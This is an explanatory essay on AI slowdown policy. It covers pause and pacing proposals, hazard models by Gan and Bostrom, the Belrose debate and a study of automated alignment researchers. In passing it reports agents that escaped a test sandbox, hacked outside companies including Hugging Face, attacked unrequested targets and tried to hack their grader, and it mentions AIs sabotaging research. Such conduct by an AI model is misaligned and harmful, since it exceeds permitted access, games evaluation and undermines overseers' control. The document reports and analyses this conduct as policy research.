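# Does slowing AI development help safety, and are large regulated firms the safest developers?

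## The two assumptions and where they come from

Slowing AI development means making AI models gain new abilities later or more slowly than they would if developers raced each other. Researchers, campaigners and, recently, the heads of AI companies have proposed it, mostly because they think developers are increasing models' power faster than anyone is learning to keep the models safe. Their proposals range from a worldwide halt to a two-week wait before a company may use a new model to help build the next one.

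Capability research makes AI models able to do more, and safety research makes them less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), testing for dangerous abilities, and safeguards such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. The boundary between capability and safety research is blurry in places. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it easier to control and easier to sell, and a law that stops capability research but allows safety research would have to classify such a method as one or the other.

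Most proposals for a slowdown assume that delay gives safety research useful time. Many also assume that large, regulated firms take safety more seriously than other developers do. People often hold both views, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Who holds these views, and who disputes them

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues for delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spend the time on alignment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire, partly because alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. If she is right, a year of delay would produce much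 less than a year of safety progress.

Anthropic is again the obvious proponent of the view that some companies are safer developers than others. In a passage that Lawfare quoted, the company described its existence as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company that succeeds commercially attracts recruits and customers, and its competitors then copy its practices to win them back. He calls this the "Race to the Top", but concedes that a company that leads the field also speeds it up.

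Strictly, this is a claim about attitude. Size is relevant because training a frontier model costs so much that only large or very well-funded firms can do it. Regulation is relevant because even Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, emphasizes that remark in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also doubts that the race is heading for a high enough standard. He argues that if the most careful company is still nowhere near careful enough, speeding up the field in order to lead it by example is not worth it.

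Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, raises a different objection, which is about power. He grants that many leaders of the frontier developers are thoughtful and serious, but he worries that whoever controls access to the frontier starts to act as its governor. His example is a policy that Anthropic adopted and then withdrew under criticism, which could silently worsen its product's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. His objection leaves open whether Anthropic's models are less likely to cause harm than a smaller developer's.

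A slowdown that a government enforces on a few large firms depends on both assumptions. Amodei favours something close to this. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. Under such a rule, employees of the regulated firms would do much of the safety work meant to fill the extra months, so the benefit depends on how seriously those firms take it. Meanwhile, developers outside the rule would keep moving, which is dangerous if those who gain ground are less careful than the regulated firms.

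Opponents of a pause rely on the same belief about careful firms. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, warned in 2023 that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one would hurt only them. This problem is much less serious if those companies are not actually safer.

### What a slowdown can consist of

A slowdown, in the broad sense, is any measure that makes AI capabilities advance later or more slowly. The proposed measures apply at different stages of a model's life cycle.

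- A pause is a halt to capability research or to training, either for a set time or until some condition is met.
- Governments or companies can lower the computing power that goes into capability research, or let it grow more slowly. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, prefer a targeted version: once automated AI research passes a danger threshold, policy would push companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.
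- A waiting period is a set time during which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones. Anthropic has imposed one of 14 days on itself, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's version has a safety exemption, a clause that lets safety research continue while other work stops.
- With a release delay, the developer finishes a model and keeps it from customers for a while. The developer can still use the model internally, so capability research may carry on at full speed.
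- Under licensing, a developer needs official approval before it trains or releases a model above some level. In 2023 David Manheim proposed an agency resembling the US Food and Drug Administration, which would wave small models through and examine frontier models for signs of danger. Amodei moved in this direction in June 2026, when he called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block dangerous models, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

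A halt to training leaves safety researchers with existing models, while a waiting period with a safety exemption gives them the newest model and keeps it from capability research for a few weeks or months. Someone could therefore reject a training pause because they accept Belrose's point about needing advanced models, and still support a waiting period.

### How the proposals developed

Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022, when, by her account, most people who worried about extinction from AI dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Her definition of slowing down included reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from risky work to other work, and halting categories of work until researchers could be confident that they were safe. Much of her argument was that such restraint is ordinary. Societies have held back human cloning, nuclear energy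 and a good deal of medical research, and scientists working on recombinant DNA once organised their own moratorium. Some of her examples show that restraint can do harm. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines for roughly three decades, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Her first guess on whether AI should be slowed down was a strong "probably".

Grace's list of the objections she had heard already included both of the disputes described above. Some people had told her that safety work might go best just before the risky models arrive, which would make early delay nearly worthless. Alexander had suggested that campaigning against AI progress would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies.

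Three months later the idea reached the general public. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The institute counts 31,810 signatures. The pause was meant to give developers and independent experts time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and to give policymakers time to build up regulators, systems for tracking large pools of computing power, liability rules and public funding for safety research. The signatories wanted research on existing systems to continue, but with a focus on making those systems safer and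 easier to interpret.

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users include many people worried about catastrophic risks. Nearly all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, and thought the world would be in roughly the same position after the pause, except that chips would be better.

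Participants defended several alternatives. One group wanted to save the pause until just before dangerous AI, when researchers would have the best models to study and the leading developers could use their head start to work on safety. Alexander pointed out that nobody may recognise that moment or know how large the head start is. Manheim and others wanted to pause until a regulator was in place. Some participants wanted a total stop, and Belrose wanted no pause at all. Quintin Pope, who feared concentrated power most, said he would support rules that help small developers catch up and oppose rules that concentrate AI in what Alexander paraphrased as "a few big, supposedly-safer corporations".

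AI companies themselves took up the idea of slowing development in 2026. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause development, loosely modelled on missile treaties, but gave few specifics, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

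A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints it in full. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. An early count found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI division, DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. The statement also spread the word "pacing", which now usually means deliberately slowing development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

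Amodei went further in September and asked for the slowdown itself. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that the Hugging Face break-in showed how a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might cause a catastrophe. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

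Amodei also wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He argued that the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and that studying them to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a little unfair to the people who signed the 2023 letter, who had a long list of things to do. But most of their list concerned rules and institutions, while Amodei was writing about alignment research. On alignment research, his view is now close to that of people who, in 2023, wanted to save a pause until the models were worth studying.

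In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He outlined legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement, and pacing in general. By then Anthropic had also begun delaying some of its own work.

### Why the assumption about delay is untested

How much a slowdown helps depends on safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research reduces later risk. Nobody has measured it. Doing so would require estimating the chance of catastrophe before and after the month's work, and people cannot agree even on the first estimate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction, described experts as split between a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and a chance above 90%. Such numbers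 are judgements about something that has never happened, and they differ too widely for a month's improvement to be detectable.

Testing the models does not solve this problem. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July statement said researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. So a month of work that raises a model's scores on safety tests may have removed a lot of risk or hardly any.

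The remaining evidence is informed opinion, which varies widely. A commentator quoted by Zvi thought that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2019, would have changed nothing, but that six extra months now "might decide how this goes" because AI agents have sped up the best alignment researchers he knows so much. Soares doubts that human security measures could contain a self-improving superintelligence. If he is right, spending extra months on them would not reduce the danger he cares about most. Fist and colleagues, who want governments to prepare for pacing, say they are not certain that its benefits outweigh its downsides.

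Amodei's claim is also an opinion, and he presents it as a belief. It concerns a year or two, while the waiting period he wants in law lasts 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would bring about a quarter of the benefit of a year only if safety research produces results evenly from month to month, and most results might instead come toward the end of long projects.

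## When delay reduces risk: the arithmetic of a slowdown

Whether a slowdown helps depends first on the speed of safety research relative to capability research, because that ratio determines how much safety knowledge researchers gain by the time developers reach a given level of capability. If a slowdown halves the speed of capability research and doesn't affect safety research, researchers gain twice as much safety knowledge on the way to each level. If it halves both speeds, developers reach each level later, with the same safety knowledge they would have had anyway.

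Slowing capabilities and safety research equally gives no research benefit and adds risk, because existing models can cause harm in every month that people run them, and a slower schedule has more of those months. The extra time might still help in other ways, such as by letting a government set up a regulator, but none of that benefit would come from safety research.

A full pause is different because capability stands still. Even if safety researchers lost most of their productivity during the pause, they would still understand the next model better than they would have without the pause. It is unclear whether that added knowledge is worth the extra months of exposure to existing models.

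### Gan's model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts these quantities into a model of a frontier developer in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). He defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which lasts 18 months at full speed.

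The developer uses 45 percent of its computing power ("compute") to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles the speed of that research. The models also do more and more of the research themselves, which makes it ten times faster by the end. Progress therefore speeds up so much that the developer crosses the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

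Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which Gan measures by the protection it gives. He multiplies the danger from every model by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves the danger. At the usual pace, S grows by about 0.086 a month, so each month of research cuts all later danger by 8.3 percent. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since developers learn some things by watching their models in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute. Moving all compute into safety research, a twentyfold increase, therefore makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

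Danger enters the model as a hazard, the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. There are two kinds, a distinction that Gan takes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the risk per month of having a model of a given capability in operation. It accumulates for as long as people run the model. Step hazard is the risk incurred by each advance to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances and not on how fast. Writing h(F) for state hazard and k(F) for step hazard per unit of capability, Gan has:

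monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of capability growth] × e^(−S)

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's scenario, full speed carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, half from state hazard and half from step hazard.

The argument about the ratio can be checked by putting these numbers into Gan's equations, which gives three results that he does not report himself. If capability research and safety research both run at half speed, step hazard is unchanged, but state hazard doubles because each model is in operation for twice as long. The probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 87.5 percent. If capability research runs at half speed while safety research keeps its usual monthly pace, the probability falls from 75 to about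 43 percent. If safety research drops below about 65 percent of its usual pace, the half-speed schedule is more dangerous than full speed.

Gan proves that in the extreme case, where safety research produces nothing, a constant limit on capability research's share of compute always increases the risk, provided that state hazard is not zero. In his scenario, cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute in that case raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

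### The condition for a pause

Suppose the developer stops for a short time, say a month, and then resumes exactly the path it would have followed. The cost of the month is the state hazard of the model it is holding, which Gan calls w. There is no step hazard, because nothing advances. The benefit is the month's growth in safety knowledge, m, which lowers every later hazard by a fraction of roughly m. If A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the month of research removes about m × A of it. So a pause lowers the risk when:

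m × A > w

A short pause helps only if the monthly growth of safety knowledge times the remaining future hazard exceeds the current monthly hazard. Gan shows that the same condition determines whether a longer pause helps, because the exposure and the benefit shrink by the same factor as knowledge accumulates.

At the beginning of the period the condition holds easily. Monthly knowledge growth is 0.086 and the hazard ahead is 1.386, so a month of research removes about 0.119 of cumulative hazard. That is about fifty times the risk incurred during the month, which is the current hazard of 0.00235. The gap is this large because the first model is fairly harmless and nearly all the danger lies ahead.

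For a 12-month pause at the start, with compute standing still, the cumulative hazard is:

H = 0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12m)) / m + 1.386 × e^(−12m)

The first term is the hazard during the year of waiting, and the second is the hazard after it, reduced by the knowledge gained that year. With m at 0.086, the terms are 0.018 and 0.493. Their sum, 0.511, corresponds to a 40 percent probability of catastrophe. An early one-year pause therefore lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

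The 40 percent is an assumption, though, because Gan chose the pace of safety research to make the formula give that answer. He took the 40 percent, the 18 months and the 75 percent from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard alignment is. Its 40 percent was also for a different policy, in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed that this policy was equivalent to a 12-month pause. His scenario therefore can't be used to estimate how much risk a year's pause would remove.

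The formula is more useful for showing what happens when the pace of safety research changes. The table shows its results when research is slower during the pause and everything after the pause is unchanged. The 40 percent figure is Gan's, and the rows below it are calculated from the formula.

| Safety research during a 12-month early pause | Hazard while waiting | Hazard afterwards | Probability of catastrophe |
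|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | none | 1.386 | 75% |
| Usual pace | 0.018 | 0.493 | 40% |
| Half the usual pace | 0.022 | 0.827 | 57% |
| A tenth of the usual pace | 0.027 | 1.250 | 72% |
| Stopped | 0.028 | 1.386 | 76% |

The pause reduces risk in every case except the last, where a year of waiting adds a little exposure and brings no benefit. From the condition above, the pause breaks even when research continues at about 2 percent of its usual pace. The benefit shrinks as research slows, from a 35-point reduction in risk at the usual pace to 18 points at half that pace and about 3 at a tenth. Anyone who shares Belrose's view that alignment research needs more advanced models is in effect predicting one of the lower rows. On these numbers, that is a reason to expect little from an early pause, but hardly a reason to think it would increase the risk.

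This result also holds if the chance of catastrophe is far below 75 percent, as most estimates are. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk reduces the hazard of waiting and the hazard ahead in the same proportion, so the break-even point does not change. If full speed carried a 10 percent risk, a year's pause with research at the usual pace would lower it to about 4 percent.

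A shorter pause has a smaller effect, roughly in proportion to its length. A three-month pause with learning at the usual pace would lower the probability from 75 to about 66 percent. The effect is larger if the freed compute goes to safety research, because learning is then 2.16 times as fast as usual. Gan finds that a year-long pause of this kind at the start leaves a 15 percent risk if the developer then follows its original schedule a year late.

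These estimates assume that what researchers learn from today's models still protects people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end of the period, the same pause leaves a risk of about 31 percent instead of 15. Gan also tries a version in which a fifth of the compute meant for safety research advances capability instead, which could well happen because the boundary between the two is blurry. In that version, a pause lowers the risk by 49 percentage points instead of 55.

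The formula also keeps compute fixed during the pause. If compute keeps growing, the developer resumes with more of it and makes up some of the lost time. In Gan's model this lowers the risk, because the developer spends less time with each dangerous model. A one-year pause early on reduces the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research produces nothing. I would not put much weight on this result, and Gan points out that it assumes a fast advance is no more dangerous per step than a slow one. Many people worry about catch-up because they expect each step to be more dangerous when progress is fast.

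### Promising a limit on both risk and delay

The AI Futures Project prefers a policy that caps risk, for example at 1 percent per company per month. A government that adopts such a cap will probably also want to limit the delay, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead. Gan asks when a regulator can promise both, given it must write the rules before it knows how productive safety research is. In his scenario, the cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, and no capability level may arrive more than 12 months late.

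Gan calculates that without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the pace of learning that Gan fitted to the 40 percent target, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, counting the 18 it would have taken anyway and the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less productive, the work takes proportionally longer, and at about 0.57 of the fitted productivity it takes all 30 months. Below that, no rule can meet both the hazard ceiling and the 12-month limit on delay, however the work is ordered, because researchers cannot produce the necessary knowledge in time.

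Even 0.57 is optimistic, since it leaves no compute for building the more capable models. Gan therefore also proposes a more practical schedule, in which the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original schedule a year late. By then compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This schedule keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value, at which point the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers would get nothing for 30 months. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan does not know whether any schedule works. If half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end, his schedule needs productivity slightly above the fitted value.

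When safety research is weak, a ceiling on monthly hazard can increase total risk. Staying under the ceiling takes 25 months of delay if safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. With the 52-month delay, the ceiling raises the total probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, if the hazards are rescaled so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. The monthly hazard is modest, but it lasts so long that the total risk exceeds that of going at full speed. A monthly ceiling only loosely limits total risk anyway, since 30 months at a hazard of 0.0492 a month would add up to a 77 percent probability of catastrophe.

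### Pausing later

Gan's basic scenario counts against saving a pause for the last moment, which some participants in the 2023 debate wanted to do. A one-month pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard by a net 0.117. The benefit shrinks the later the pause begins, and from about month 16 of 18, pausing increases the risk. By month 15, the model the developer would keep running during the pause is more than twenty times as dangerous to operate as the first one. That offsets most of the benefit of pausing, even though about three quarters of the total hazard still lies ahead.

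The AI Futures Project holds the opposite view about timing. It cares most about slowing down late, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. Gan tests part of this argument by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. With that change alone, the best time to pause is still the very beginning. Assuming instead that half of the early knowledge becomes useless also makes little difference. Under both assumptions, the best start for a 12-month pause moves to month 9, and the pause lowers the risk by 48 points instead of 45. If the advance is slower and takes 36 months, the best start moves to month 26, and the gain from waiting is about 6 points. In these versions, the date matters much less than whether the pause happens at all, although a pause in the last weeks could still be harmful.

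Timing matters more for a rule that allows developers to use only older models for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests a minimum age of nine months, which would work like a long waiting period. Such a rule slows research most when the newest models are much better than the older ones, so in Gan's scenario most of the delay comes near the end, when state hazard is highest. Gan sets the lag to produce a year's delay and tests it under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. The results range from a 12-point rise in risk to a 36-point fall. An early pause that shifts the freed compute to safety research lowers the risk under all ten, by 21 to 68 points. The AI Futures Project also favors the rule because it postpones the moment when AIs are capable enough to sabotage the research and align their successors to themselves. Gan's equations leave out this benefit.

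### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a stronger case for a late pause, but his aim is to give people alive today the longest and best lives, whereas Gan's is to minimise the chance of catastrophe. For people alive today, waiting has a large downside that has nothing to do with AI, because about 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence, if it goes well, could cure disease and reverse ageing.

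Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people would live an average of 40 more years without it, and about 1,400 more if it gave them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. This mostly shows how much a very large possible gain can dominate an average. Few people would accept a risk that high, and Bostrom's later models give each additional year of life less value than the one before.

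Once he allows for a choice of date, the best delay is longest when safety research is slow enough to take years but fast enough to justify the wait. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people keep dying, so he again favours an early launch. The exception is when the initial risk is extreme and research is achieving almost nothing, in which case in his model it is best never to launch. Under Gan's condition, by contrast, more productive research always makes a given pause more valuable, since the only harm from waiting is the hazard from the AI model in operation.

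Bostrom argues for a late pause because he expects safety research to go fastest soon after the decisive system exists. Before then, researchers can only study its predecessors, and progress is moderate. Once they have the system itself, he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best policy in his analysis is to pause for between a few months and a few years after the system is ready and before deploying it widely. In some cases he would speed up the earlier phase to reach the productive one sooner.

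Bostrom and Gan disagree partly about the size of that burst, which Bostrom assumes and nobody has observed, and partly about what happens to the finished system during the pause. Bostrom imagines researchers probing it under controlled conditions while, in his main version, people face only the ordinary risk of dying. Gan's developer keeps its model in operation, with the state hazard that involves. If developers can contain a very capable system while they study it, w in Gan's condition is small and a late pause looks good. If the system is likely to escape, or if the developer withholds it from customers but uses it heavily inside the company, Gan's warning about late pauses applies.

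Bostrom's model also lets a developer learn from safety tests, which Gan's does not. The developer should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix the length of the pause in advance. The tests in his model can identify a terrible system but can rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and they help only if somebody is willing to act on the results.

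In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk. That omission matters because anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept much longer delays for the same reduction in risk. One critic on LessWrong expected people to cite the paper loosely as support for acceleration anyway.

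Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) presents an older and simpler model, which weighs the background risk that builds up while humanity waits against the one-off risk of deploying superintelligence. As Bostrom summarises the result, the best time to deploy is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. If that risk were 0.1 percent a year, humanity should keep waiting for as long as another year of research raises the chance of a safe deployment by more than 0.1 percent of its current value. Gan's condition is close to this one, and he acknowledges the connection, but in his model the risk of waiting comes from the AI models already in operation.

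Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, because such actors may deploy a technology sooner if it is safer.

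## How far safety research depends on more capable models

In Gan's model, a one-year pause in capability development loses most of its benefit if safety research runs at a tenth of its usual pace during that year. Holding back capability could slow safety research in three ways. Researchers may have no model that shows the behaviour they need to study. Techniques that make models both safer and more useful may arrive later, and so may AI systems that could do safety research themselves.

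### Whether researchers run out of things to study

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) described alignment research as a feedback loop in which researchers observe what a model does, choose a correction, apply it and observe again. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would confine them to models of that strength or weaker. She thought researchers could already align such models pretty well, so they would have little left to learn from them. She didn't count jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into harmful answers, as evidence of poor alignment, because people can manipulate even a well-meaning human.

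As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. She thought the results were poor. She wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had admitted failure, and that most people now saw Stuart Russell's "assistance games", in which a machine learns what a person wants by helping them, as irrelevant to modern AI. She expected a pause to bring another such "winter", in which false speculations would become orthodoxy because nobody could run the experiments to refute them.

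Some of the people Belrose cited disagreed with her reading. Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's, replied that he did not consider assistance games irrelevant, although he had moved to a problem he found more pressing. Alex Turner, whom she also cited, did think they were mostly irrelevant. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, took the institute's admission to be partly facetious. Belrose's history also fits poorly with her leading example of progress, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Researchers were developing RLHF before GPT-3 existed, and Shah credited a lot of the early work to Russell's own group. RLHF proved its worth only once there were capable models to use it on, which supports Belrose on that point, but the earlier period still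 produced useful research.

Zach Furman argued that Belrose had conflated two claims. Alignment research before 2020 may well have been less useful than later research, but a pause would not necessarily bring back the cause, which was that early researchers did not know what kind of system advanced AI would be. By 2023 most people expected it to come from deep learning, the technique behind GPT-4, so lessons from GPT-4 would probably apply at least in part to later systems. Belrose later said she did not literally expect a return to pure theory, but did expect research to be considerably worse.

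The crux is how much lower, and the people who replied could only guess. Tom McGrath, who had done interpretability work on the game-playing system AlphaZero, valued one year of current progress above ten years of research from before 2018. That ratio would put a pause in the most pessimistic rows of Gan's table, but it compares having useful models with having none, and researchers would still have the existing models during a pause. A commenter called Larks thought GPT-4 offered plenty of work for about six months. Greg Colbourn thought it could supply hundreds of doctoral theses, or five years of experiments, and pointed out that interpretability researchers were still struggling with models the size of GPT-2.

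Colbourn's point fits an exchange about how well people understood the models of the time. Belrose called neural networks "white boxes" because researchers can read and change every number inside them and can use those numbers in training to correct behaviour. Byrnes answered that a trained model resembles a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Another commenter added that researchers needed weeks or months to understand tiny parts of models two generations old. If interpretability was at that stage in 2023, a lack of more capable models was not holding it back.

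Anthropic's published views offer a better argument for using frontier models than the history does. In Aaron Scher's summary, some dangers appear only in powerful systems, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see whether a fix still works as models grow. Nick Laing, who described himself as "a non-AI guy", replied that this is a reason to give safety researchers the best existing model, but not obviously a reason to build a better one.

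These views date from 2023, and informed people disagreed even then. Holden Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready* that people could already learn "a huge amount" by studying the models of the time. He would have wanted a worldwide pause if everyone had shared his views on the risks. Amodei still agrees with Belrose about 2023, but he calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to fail in the ways that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Those agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software that graded them.

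Belrose was right that some important failures would become visible only in later models. Her argument is much weaker against a slowdown now, because those failures have appeared and researchers have hardly begun to explain them. The same argument could also be made against a slowdown at almost any time, since the newest model will nearly always be the most informative. The relevant question is whether researchers still have much to learn from existing models.

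Belrose had other reasons to oppose a pause and considered several of them sufficient on their own. She feared that capabilities would jump suddenly when the pause ended, that research would move to less careful countries, and that if governments ever did enforce a pause worldwide, it would lead to tyranny. She also put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 percent, so she expected less benefit from extra research than most supporters of a pause did.

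### Methods that make models both safer and more useful

RLHF is the best-known method of this kind. Belrose listed it alongside Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and revises its own answers using written principles, and training on text generated by a better-behaved model. She expected critics to object that such methods also raise capability, and answered that this proved her point. She argued that alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable", so alignment research may not be able to flourish while capability research is on hold.

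Rafael Harth replied that these methods achieve less than Belrose thought, because RLHF may only teach a model to play a nicer character without adopting the goals behind it. He added that most alignment thinkers had always expected AI to become good at working out what people want, and had considered it dangerous anyway. Belrose answered that a model has internalised a goal if it keeps pursuing it in new situations, which researchers can test. Delaying a successor to RLHF would reduce safety only a little if Harth is right, but could reduce it substantially if Belrose is.

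The effect of a slowdown on safety research depends largely on what it stops. RLHF changes the behaviour of an existing model, so researchers could still develop methods like it under a limit on the size of training runs, but not under a ban on everything that makes models more useful. Karnofsky's ideal pause would end work on general capabilities but still let people train models to resist jailbreaks. He conceded that policy could not separate the two perfectly.

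People who believe that alignment and capabilities research are inseparable can also reach the opposite conclusion from Belrose's. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes that someone sufficiently afraid of capability breakthroughs could argue for stopping ordinary alignment research as well. He disagrees, because he thinks the main purpose of restraint is to make room for alignment research on real systems, including research done by AI systems.

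### AI systems as safety researchers

Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, and that automated research is a core part of the solution. If he is right, a slowdown could delay the arrival of most of the safety workforce. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports how well automated researchers already perform on one kind of task.

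They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten failures to reduce:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- compliance with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
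- concealing uncertainty

The models they had to repair were small open-weight ones, meaning that anyone can download them, with between two and seven billion parameters.

Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each one read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

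share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 60 to 70 out of 100 would have closed a quarter of the gap. The final score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method got zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. The rules disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and forbade the researchers to copy answers from a stronger model.

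Scores rose on all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is some evidence against inseparability, since the methods made models behave better without making them generally more capable.

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people for comparison, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour and a human $150. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

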